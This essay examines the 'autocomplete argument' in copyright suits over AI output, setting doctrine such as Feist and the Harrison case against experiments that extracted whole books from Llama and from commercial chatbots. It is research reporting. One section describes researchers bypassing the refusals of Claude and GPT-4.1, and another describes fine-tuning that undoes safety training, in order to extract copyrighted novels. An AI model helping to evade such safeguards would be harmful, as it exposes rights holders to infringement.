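# The autocomplete argument in copyright cases over AI output

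## What the autocomplete argument says and how copyright law tests it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of existing writing, much of it under copyright, and the trained models sometimes produce passages that match that writing word for word. Copyright holders have sued over both the training and the output. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending suits over generative AI, most of them challenging the training and a growing number challenging the output.

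Developers often respond to copyright claims over a model's output by describing how the model works. They argue that it only predicts the next word, so it generates text rather than copying it. This is called the autocomplete argument, after the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a trained model has no library of texts to consult. It runs a prompt through a fixed set of numbers to calculate a probability for every word that might come next. The same calculation can produce a new limerick or a line from a famous novel, and most of the output matches no existing text. On this view, when a passage does match an existing one, the cause is either the regularity of language or a user who typed the opening and pressed for more, and the model's maker has no more copied the passage than a typewriter's maker would have.

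The autocomplete argument combines three claims, each of which can succeed or fail independently. The first, about generation, is that the program composed the output one word at a time and so copied nothing. The second, about storage, is that the model holds no copy from which it could reproduce anything. The third, about the user, is that whoever typed the prompt made the copy, if anyone did. A defendant can lose on the storage claim and still win on the claim about the user.

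The large developers have made all of these claims, in and out of court. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) quotes Google telling the US Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model, and OpenAI describing its model as a "large string of numbers" that reflects "statistical relationships". When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and exhibited long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI blamed the prompts. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) quotes its reply that this was "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". The paper also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who mocked the newspaper's case by suggesting a lawsuit against a toothpick company, on the grounds that a toothpick's length, measured precisely enough, converted to binary and translated into English, would contain today's lead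 article.

Copyright holders have an answer to each claim, but they can also use the whole argument against the developer. If the program only predicts from its training data, then that data is the obvious source of a long word-for-word passage. A human author accused of copying can point to a lifetime of other sources, but a developer who insists that its model only predicts from its training data has conceded a good part of the copyright holder's case.

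### Next-token prediction, step by step

Lemley and Cooper use the example prompt "The dog barked at the". The program first splits it into *tokens*, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may be two or more.

Next the program combines the tokens with the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. In training, the developer repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. This happens an immense number of times. The target of training is therefore the text itself, one token after another. The need to fit all the other texts with the same weights usually prevents the model from reproducing any particular one.

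The calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dog barked at the", the word "cat" will rank above "chair" or "moon". To use invented figures, "cat" might get 30 per cent, "mailman" 20 per cent and "moon" 1 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

A separate rule, *decoding*, picks one token from the list. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it picks "cat" every time. Sampled decoding picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so it picks "cat" in about three runs out of ten and "moon" in about one out of a hundred. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt, computes a new list for "The dog barked at the cat", and repeats the process until it stops.

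The randomness that defendants often stress enters only at the decoding step. The weights are the same on every run, so a given prompt produces the same probabilities. With greedy decoding, the text is also the same, apart from small differences that hardware and software settings can cause.

The chance that sampling will produce one particular passage is a product of the chances at each step:

P(passage | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

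The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token in a fifty-token passage (just under forty English words) an even chance, the probability of the whole passage is one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. To reproduce the passage in 95 runs out of 100, the model must give each correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 99.9 per cent. Even to reproduce it once in a thousand runs, it needs an average of about 87 per cent. One success in a thousand tries is therefore not a fluke, which is why Lemley and Cooper treat that rate, in their own experiments, as strong evidence that the model has retained the text.

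High probability is evidence of a particular source only if the passage is long and the language itself does not determine its wording. Every competent model will give "Thursday" a probability near 1 after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," for example, and that is not evidence of any one source.

### Memorization, and the product around the model

Researchers call this retention *memorization*. Cooper and Grimmelmann define it for lawyers: a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Memorization is a property of the model and exists whether or not anyone prompts the model. *Extraction* means deliberately prompting a model to output memorized text. *Regurgitation* means the model outputs memorized text when nobody is trying to extract it.

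When a model has memorized a passage, its list of probabilities has one very large entry at each step. Many grammatical sentences could begin with "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B puts nearly all its probability on the one that opens the first Harry Potter novel. Lemley and Cooper see nothing in the English language that explains this.

The same reasoning answers the toothpick argument. Someone can find a newspaper article in the length of a toothpick only by already having the article and building it into the method of measuring and translating that length. Lemley and Cooper make the same point about Microsoft Word, which contains *Hamlet* only in a very generous sense, because a user has to type the play to get it out. The useful question about any prompt is how much of the output it supplied, and a one-sentence prompt that returns pages of a novel did not supply those pages.

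The user claim still has some force, because even if the text came from the weights, only people deliberately trying to extract it may ever see it. According to Lemley and Cooper, researchers have seldom studied how often regurgitation happens in ordinary use and understand it poorly. Whether that frequency matters legally depends on the rules of direct and secondary liability.

Most people use a language model through a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, which combines the model with other software. Smit compares the model to an engine and the product to the car. A product may filter its output and block a passage that the model has memorized, so failing to find the passage in the output does not show that the model hasn't memorized it. A chatbot that searches the web before answering can also reproduce a page it has just fetched, and a match with that page is not evidence about the model's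 weights.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a suit brought by authors, the judge observed that software filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs, and that the authors did not allege that an infringing copy had ever reached a user. *AI and copyright*, a survey of the case law by the law firm Clifford Chance, interprets the judge as treating memorization inside the model as irrelevant to infringement where the filters work.

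### What a claimant in the United States must prove

The basic test for copyright infringement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). The claimant must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. Feist, a publisher of telephone directories, had taken listings from the directory of Rural, a small Kansas telephone company. Feist's book contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fictitious subscribers Rural had invented to catch copiers. The copying was clear, but Rural lost because copyright does not protect facts or obvious arrangements, and its listings were names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order.

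Copying is not always infringement, so the second element of the test has two parts, which *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, treats separately. *Copying in fact* means that the defendant took from the claimant's work. Direct evidence of this is rare, so claimants usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities that coincidence would not explain. These similarities may be in unprotected material, as with Rural's four imaginary subscribers. *Substantial similarity* means that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. In that court, the works must be similar both in an objective comparison of specific expressive elements and in the impression of an ordinary reasonable observer.

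The trustee for the songwriter Randy Wolfe claimed that "Stairway to Heaven" copied Wolfe's "Taurus". The claim failed because the jury found that the songs were not similar in their protected elements, even though it also found that Led Zeppelin's Jimmy Page and Robert Plant had access to "Taurus". On appeal, the judges wrote that access "in no way can prove substantial similarity" and abolished the court's "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access had lowered the degree of similarity a claimant needed to show.

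Access is often hard to prove in disputes between songwriters, but a claimant against an AI developer can prove it by showing that the work was in the training data. The claimant must still show that the output resembles the work, however strong the proof of access. Several American judges have therefore dismissed claims that every output of a model infringes the copyright in every work it was trained on.

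### Independent creation and subconscious copying

Neither element depends on the defendant's state of mind. Someone who copies in good faith still infringes, and intent mainly affects damages. US law allows higher statutory damages for wilful infringement and lower ones for innocent infringement.

*Independent creation*, which means making the same or a similar work without drawing on the earlier one, does excuse a defendant. In Feist, the Supreme Court borrowed an old illustration in which two poets who don't know each other write identical poems. Each poem is original, and each poet has a copyright. Courts call independent creation a complete defence, but the label is a little misleading because the defendant is really denying copying in fact, which the claimant has to prove.

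The generation claim is a technical version of a claim of independent creation. On this view, the program built the passage from scratch, token by token, and ended up with the same words the author had already written. George Harrison made a very similar argument about "My Sweet Lord" in an American court fifty years ago.

In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Owen had to decide whether George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", a Chiffons hit that had topped the American charts for five weeks. Harrison said he had slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and started playing two chords over and over, fitting the words "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to them. Others joined in, and the melody reached its final shape about a week later in a London studio, where the musician Billy Preston was recording the song. Harrison could not recall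 exactly how the crucial notes had emerged.

The judge believed that Harrison had not copied deliberately. He thought Harrison had tried one possibility after another until a combination pleased him, and that it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember. Because the two songs were virtually identical and Harrison had had access to the earlier one, the judge found infringement, "even though subconsciously accomplished".

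Harrison's composing closely parallels next-token prediction. Nobody disputed that the song took shape step by step, through trial and selection, without a score of "He's So Fine" in front of him, but this did not help him. Nor did anyone have to ask whether his brain contained a copy of "He's So Fine" in any legal sense. A court faced with an infringing output can likewise find copying in fact without deciding whether model weights are a "copy", a question on which courts in Munich and London have given opposite answers. The storage argument is therefore mostly irrelevant to a claim about output alone.

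The case has limits because Owen relied on an unusually exact match: one short phrase four times, then another, with the same harmonies and even the same grace note in the same place. Harrison's own expert witness admitted that he had never come across the sequence elsewhere, although the individual phrases were common. The case does not help a claimant whose work shares only a few ordinary words with the output. The legal scholar Christopher Buccafusco would abandon the doctrine of subconscious copying, along with independent creation, and have courts look only at how similar and how different the works are. Under his approach, how the output was produced, whether by autocomplete or by inspiration, would not matter.

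### What the defence could mean for a model that trained on the work

The easiest case for independent creation is a model whose training data contained none of the work. But passages can enter the data through quotations and pirated copies, and developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that such chains make it harder to prove copying in the usual way, by showing access and similarity, because after several generations an output may resemble the work even though the developer never handled it.

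Where the work was in the training data, the defence has to be narrower. The developer concedes access and argues that the output did not draw on that work. This will sometimes be true, since the shared words may be a stock phrase or both texts may quote a third. A training set may hold billions of items, and Clifford Chance point out that linking an output to one of them can be hard when many others cover the same subject, and much easier when only one document does.

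The defence can be made precise as a counterfactual claim that a similar model, trained on everything except this work, would have produced the passage with roughly the same probability. This is true of "Thursday" after "Wednesday" but almost certainly false of several paragraphs of a novel, for the reason shown by the arithmetic of the fifty-token passage. No statute or court has adopted this test, and training a second large model to apply it would be prohibitively expensive, though comparison with existing models that were not trained on the work can come close. The test still matches the legal question about the two poets, which is whether the second poem would exist without the first.

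Defendants prefer to compare a model to a human reader. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that its models resemble a person who has read a book and put it down. Smit traces the effect of such metaphors on judges. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup likened the authors' complaint about competition from AI writing to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because a schoolchild is not a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. Both judges were deciding whether training is fair use, the US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, not whether an output infringed.

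The comparison with humans does not favour the defendant when the claim concerns outputs. Writing out a poem from memory and publishing it can infringe copyright, even though memorizing it does not, as the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz remarks in a passage that Smit quotes. Harrison was held liable for a song he had copied from memory without realizing it.

Copyright holders' favourite metaphor is "compression", which they took from the industry. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, boasted in 2022 that a hundred terabytes of images had been "squished" into a file of two to four gigabytes, and artists suing the company included the claim in their complaint. Lemley and Cooper defend the word in its technical sense. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, so a model that only predicts text can still be compressing it. They add that compression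 may keep only broad patterns from most of the data while preserving a few works almost perfectly. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of these lawsuits, so this argument does not come from the copyright holders' side. Autocomplete is also a metaphor, and it helps the defendants because it brings to mind the phone feature, which suggests a word or two rather than a whole chapter.

### Two meanings of "plausible"

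Engineers call a continuation of a text plausible when it reads like something that could well come next. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta had used in training, and got back a hard-boiled monologue that fit the opening but was not the text of the book. The monologue named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The name is evidence that the model had drawn on the novel or on writing about it, but a bare name is not protected expression. The experiment is therefore some evidence of copying in fact and little evidence of substantial similarity.

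Lawyers use "plausibility" for the test that a complaint must pass before the parties gather evidence. It comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that the regional phone companies had secretly agreed not to compete, noting that none had entered another's territory. The Court held that this was not enough, because the companies' behaviour was equally consistent with each pursuing its own interest. A complaint must allege facts that make the unlawful explanation plausible, not merely conceivable. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that the rule governs all federal civil suits. A judge sets aside bare legal conclusions, takes the remaining factual allegations as true, and asks whether they allow a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. Liability must be more than a mere possibility, but it need not be probable.

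*Twombly* was an antitrust case, but it raises the same problem as the two poets. Two parties have done the same thing, and the judge must ask whether one followed the other or each acted alone. Independent creation remains the natural explanation when a complaint quotes a shared half-sentence, but it becomes very hard to believe when the complaint quotes six matching paragraphs.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge may decide questions of law, such as whether a model is a *derivative work* (a work based on an earlier one, like a translation) merely because a book was in its training data. When the complaint contains both the work and the output, the judge may also compare them and dismiss the claim if no reasonable jury could find them substantially similar. The judge may not decide disputed facts, such as whether a model memorized a book, whether its weights hold "only statistical relationships",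 or whether the claimant manipulated the prompts. A developer may be right about all of these, but they have to be settled later, on evidence.

The autocomplete argument consists largely of factual assertions, so it rarely ends a well-pleaded output case at the outset. A judge who lets a claim proceed has not found that anyone copied anything. The claimant can then demand documents, training data and access for testing, and the argument depends on what the tests find.

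## Harry Potter in Llama and what extraction experiments show

Researchers can test the generation claim. If a model composes every passage afresh from the general patterns of a language, nobody should be able to get a long copyrighted text out of it word for word without typing in most of that text first.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the entire first Harry Potter novel when given its first few words. The same model could reproduce almost nothing of many other books tested, although Meta had trained it on those too.

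### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The researchers worked with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. With the weights, a researcher can calculate the probability that a model will output a given passage by feeding in the true text and multiplying the probabilities the model gives each successive token. This requires no sampling of outputs, so it works even when the passage is so unlikely that no one would ever see the model produce it.

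The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used in training its Llama models. They drew 100 titles at random and chose the rest by hand, including books by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*, bestsellers and some very obscure titles.

For each book, the researchers took a stretch of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly as printed. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in a thousand. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

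The table shows coverage under three stricter cut-offs for two books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. All three models' training data included Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | Book | At least 1 try in 100 | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
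| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* rises to about 96.3 per cent at the original cut-off of one in a thousand. The same model's extraction rate is only about 0.6 per cent across random passages from all of Books3. Developers rely on averages like this when they call memorization a rare bug. The average is correct, but a copyright claim concerns a particular book, and the model has memorized a few books almost whole, including George Orwell's *1984*.

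How much of a book a model memorizes depends as much on the developer's choices as on the book. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* is about 49 per cent, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba reach about 4 and 6 per cent. Within each size class, Meta's newer models generally memorized more than its older ones. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some texts more than others. Popular books tend to be memorized, plausibly because the training data contains many copies and quotations of them. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training.

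### From six tokens to a whole novel

Someone who had to supply 50 tokens of a novel to get the next 50 would need half the book to get the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from a single six-token prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D".

For decoding they used *beam search*, which keeps several candidate continuations at once (eight here) and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest overall probability. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt and settings give the same text. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, and about a hundred lines of code fed its output back as the next prompt. Once the prompt exceeded 3,000 tokens, the code discarded the oldest tokens first, so the opening words soon dropped out and the model was continuing only from its own output.

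The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers helped it by inserting the heading of the next one, such as "CHAPTER THREE". With this help, it continued through all 304 pages. The result scored 0.992 against the published book, on a scale where 1 means that two texts match word for word. The differences were mostly in spacing, capital letters and marks for italics, though the output occasionally lacked a one-line paragraph.

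This is the best evidence against the general claim about generation. For this book and this model, it also weakens the claim about the user, because a person who typed three words and an initial did not supply the novel's text.

Cooper and colleagues call the *Harry Potter* result an extreme case, and most of their 200 books showed far less memorization. At the other extreme, coverage of *Sandman Slim* stays below 0.4 per cent for every model and cut-off, although the book was in the training data. A court that heard only about *Harry Potter* could wrongly conclude that training a model on a book puts the book in the model. Results for most works by the *Kadrey* authors are closer to those for *Sandman Slim*. Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* is a striking exception, and its results differ from those for his other books. The researchers infer that class actions are poorly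 suited to memorization claims, because courts must decide book by book and model by model whether a model copied significant expression.

A failure to extract text is weaker evidence than a success, though, because a procedure can miss text that the model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. In a case about *Beloved*, the defendant could accurately cite the first figure and the claimant the second.

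### Prediction and reproduction in numbers

The probability of a passage is easier to understand as an average per token (again a geometric mean). Every row below is for a 50-token passage.

| Probability of the passage | Average per token | Tries needed, on average, for one copy | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | about 1 | Near-certain reproduction |
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 1,000 | Cut-off in the book experiments |
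| 10⁻¹⁶ | 47.9% | 10¹⁶ | Most probable passage of an unseen novel, with prompts of 200 tokens or more |
| 10⁻²¹ | 38.0% | 10²¹ | Highest of the maximum values for four unseen books, with 50-token prompts |
| 10⁻²⁷ | 28.8% | 10²⁷ | Lowest of those four maximum values |

The last three rows come from books published after Meta's training data for Llama 3.1 ends, so the model cannot have memorized them. The value of 10⁻¹⁶ comes from Cooper and colleagues' test of Emily Henry's 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, only one of about 62,000 passages reached that probability. The two smaller values come from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which used four recent books, each by a writer with an older title in Books3. The two sets of figures can be compared because both measure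 50-token continuations, but the prompts and books differ, and the longer prompts probably account for some of the gap.

On the most predictable passage of a novel it had never seen, the model gave the author's actual next token (a word or part of a word) close to an even chance, fifty times in a row. That is very good prediction, and defendants are accurate in calling it prediction. The model would still produce the whole passage only once in ten quadrillion tries. In the parts of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces half the time, the average probability per token is 98.6 per cent.

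Raising the probability of each correct token from 48 per cent to 87 per cent makes a fifty-token passage roughly ten trillion times more probable. A court does not have to choose between prediction and reproduction, because next-token prediction reproduces a passage when training has pushed the probability of each correct token close to 1. A typist copying a novel also produces it one word after another. Deciding whether a passage is a copy requires knowing how probable it was and how probable it would have been if the model had not been trained on it.

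That second figure is the counterfactual behind independent creation, and the controls are the closest anyone has come to measuring it. Researchers can keep the model and change the book, as they did with the 2025 novel, or keep the book and change the model. Cooper and colleagues did the latter with Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. They tested the book on Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, and could extract text in just four small areas. All four were well-known quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4's training data plainly included those quotations from other sources but not Coates's own prose, which the model could not produce through skill at English alone.

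Defendants can also attribute a match to luck by comparing the model to a monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually type Shakespeare. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to stop using this comparison. A good language model does not hit keys at random, and the number of tries it would need to produce a given text matters more than whether it could produce it at all. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

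### Commercial systems

Llama's weights are public, and the experiments on it used versions that only continue a text, without the training that makes a chatbot decline some requests. A developer could fairly object that its customers never use such a model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They asked each system to continue the opening of a book word for word and, if the continuation was even roughly right, kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book each system had reproduced, counting only long, nearly verbatim passages.

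Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. These are the results of a single run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| System | Developer | Safeguards bypassed? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 76.8% |
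| Grok 3 | xAI | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Yes | 4.0% |

The figure for GPT-4.1 reflects its safeguards and perhaps not how much of the book it memorized. GPT-4.1 took about twenty times as many attempts as Claude to start producing the text, and it refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between systems, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking.

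The researchers tried eleven books that were still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. From Claude, however, they obtained almost the entire text (at least 94 per cent) of two books in copyright and two in the public domain. They had mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the sample leans towards books that are easy to extract. They reported their findings to the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November Anthropic had withdrawn the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series from its chat interface, but in December the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

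The claim that the user is responsible for the copy is stronger for some models than for others. It is fairly strong when the user has to get past a refusal before any text appears, and weak when the user asks Gemini to continue a story and gets most of a novel. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had neither kind of evidence, because the plaintiffs did not show that the models could reproduce their books to any great extent.

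### What makes a match good evidence

A careless experiment can appear to show copying where there is none, usually because the match is too short, the text was already in the prompt, or nobody checked how often the same procedure succeeds on text the model wasn't trained on.

Researchers generally count text as extracted only if it matches at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 English words, because a model can produce shorter matches through ordinary prediction. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers have published its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data, and of 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries written in 2024, after the data ends. With greedy decoding, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on and about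 1.84 per cent of those it had not seen, so about 24 per cent of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. When the researchers asked for 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from one passage, which turned out to have been in the training data after all.

A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so the repetition isn't evidence of memorization. A less obvious version of this problem has appeared in published research. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and infers memorization if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It succeeds with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, and it succeeded equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen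 Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, which could not have been in the training data. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the method cannot establish that. The toothpick argument deserves an answer here, because an elaborate enough search can find a prompt that itself supplies the text.

Controls deal with all of these problems, and Cooper and colleagues build a formal test from them. To find out whether a model has memorized certain passages, a researcher collects, say, 5,000 *controls*, which are passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have seen, and scores them with exactly the procedure used on the suspect passages. To accept no more than one false alarm in a thousand, the researcher sets the threshold at the fifth-highest control score. A suspect passage counts as memorized only if it scores above that threshold. If the procedure leaks text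 through the prompt, the controls also score highly, the threshold rises, and nothing passes.

The probability a passage must reach to count as memorized depends heavily on its length. In the Wikipedia experiment, the threshold was 95 per cent for ten tokens but about nine in a million for 50 tokens. The one-in-a-thousand cut-off in the *Harry Potter* experiments was therefore very cautious, and the coverage figures almost certainly understate how much Llama had memorized.

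A lawsuit usually concerns one book rather than a sample of passages. To measure memorization of individual books, Cooper and colleagues used the four recent books as controls. They counted a passage from an older book as memorized only if its probability was higher than that of every passage in the book's newer counterpart. By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

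The method has weaknesses that an opposing expert would look for. The newer book may quote older writing, as the recent *Hunger Games* prequel quotes Poe's "The Raven", and researchers have to find and remove such passages from the controls. There may also be no closely matched newer book. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so a claim that a model has memorized a Sherlock Holmes story must rest on a looser comparison with other prose. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because the test limits false positives but doesn't measure how many memorized passages it misses.

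Most of the memorized text would never come out in practice. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word within 100,000 tries per passage, or 18.7 per cent if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues propose to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the control test and can also be extracted within a realistic number of tries. Memorized text that nobody can extract does not infringe as output, but it could matter a great deal to a claim that the model itself contains a copy, which is a separate legal question.

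### The dispute over fine-tuning

These standards are already disputed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported that they had made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of individual copyrighted books without giving them any text from those books. They did this by *fine-tuning* the models, which means continuing a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. Each example paired a plot summary of an excerpt with the excerpt itself, so the models learned to expand summaries into prose. The researchers then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books left out of the fine-tuning.

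After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other writers, in unbroken runs of up to about 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf, whose novels are in the public domain, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on synthetic stories produced far less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models already contained the books and that the companies' safety training had only hidden them. The basic version of Llama 3.1 405B reached a coverage of 92 per cent. Training it as a chatbot reduced that to 10.5 to 24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it again to 49.7 to 80.3 per cent.

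In September 2026 A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, replied in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the coverage figures rest on an invalid measurement. Cooper also co-authored the Llama experiments, the tests on commercial systems and the work on controls, so most of the evidence on one side of this dispute comes from one group. Until December 2025 Cooper worked for Microsoft, a defendant in the New York Times case. Cooper wrote the critique because actual and prospective claimants were asking whether they could cite the fine-tuning paper in court.

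The main objection is that Liu and colleagues counted matches that were too short. They asked for 100 versions of every excerpt, which yields about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. They then marked as covered every run of five or more consecutive words that matched the book anywhere. The usual minimum is 37, and any competent writer could produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table". Cooper points out that in 24 of the 243 results, reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though the model never produced more than 20 consecutive words of the requested excerpt.

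Cooper also objects that the summaries used as prompts give away too much, since they keep the order of events, many of the names and sometimes exact phrases. Liu and colleagues remove any stretch of five words that appears in both the prompt and the output, but a model told that Frodo and Sam decided to go down to the marsh can still write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without ever having read it. Cooper argues that the right control would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which Liu and colleagues did not do. They did fine-tune models on synthetic stories, and they describe the result as almost no extraction. Yet GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment, against 6.3 per cent with no fine-tuning. If 19.4 per cent counts as almost no extraction in a control, the same score in the main results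 cannot show that a model memorized a fifth of a book.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but a revised version of their paper bears on both points. They now break coverage down by the length of the match, and 76.6 per cent of it in the experiments across authors comes from runs of five to nine words, which largely supports the complaint about length. They also estimate how much coverage arises by chance, by comparing a book with what the fine-tuned models wrote when asked about an unrelated one. The average is 11.1 per cent, against 35.2 per cent for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 48.5 per cent across authors. Coverage is therefore well above chance, although chance would account for about a quarter to a third of the average score.

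That comparison does not settle the question of leakage, because a summary of one book cannot leak the words of another. Liu and colleagues instead checked whether summaries that share more words with the excerpt lead to longer matches, and found almost no correlation across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs. But they measured the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper never suggested that leakage could explain long matches. The doubt is about the short runs of matching words that make up most of the coverage.

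A claimant could still rely on the long runs of matching text. Cooper accepts that they are genuine extraction, and a summary half the length of an excerpt cannot determine several hundred consecutive words of it. But no court should treat the figure of 85 to 90 per cent as the share of a book that a model has memorized until someone has run the missing control.

The two sides also disagree about what the results mean for the market. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could let readers obtain books without paying for them. Cooper answers that the matches are fragments scattered through other text, and that only someone who already owns the book could find them and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of the experiments alone cost about $11,500.

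A developer might say that its model learned a novel from excerpts posted online and never from a pirated copy. Liu and colleagues searched two very large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words were absent in that exact form, but only about 13 per cent were absent when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, so much of this text is on the web in slightly altered form. Eighty of their 81 books also appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. The evidence that models learned from whole pirated copies is circumstantial, and it is stronger for the longest passages than for the rest.

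### Regurgitation in ordinary use

All these experiments set out to extract text, and there is little direct evidence about people who are not trying to. The closest test of an ordinary request comes from the fine-tuning study. Before any fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same plot summaries and asked for a passage in the author's style. Its longest verbatim run across 81 books was 26 words. Coverage averaged 7.4 per cent, below the level they later attributed to chance in the fine-tuned models. This suggests that users who ask GPT-4o to imitate a novelist seldom get the novelist's own sentences.

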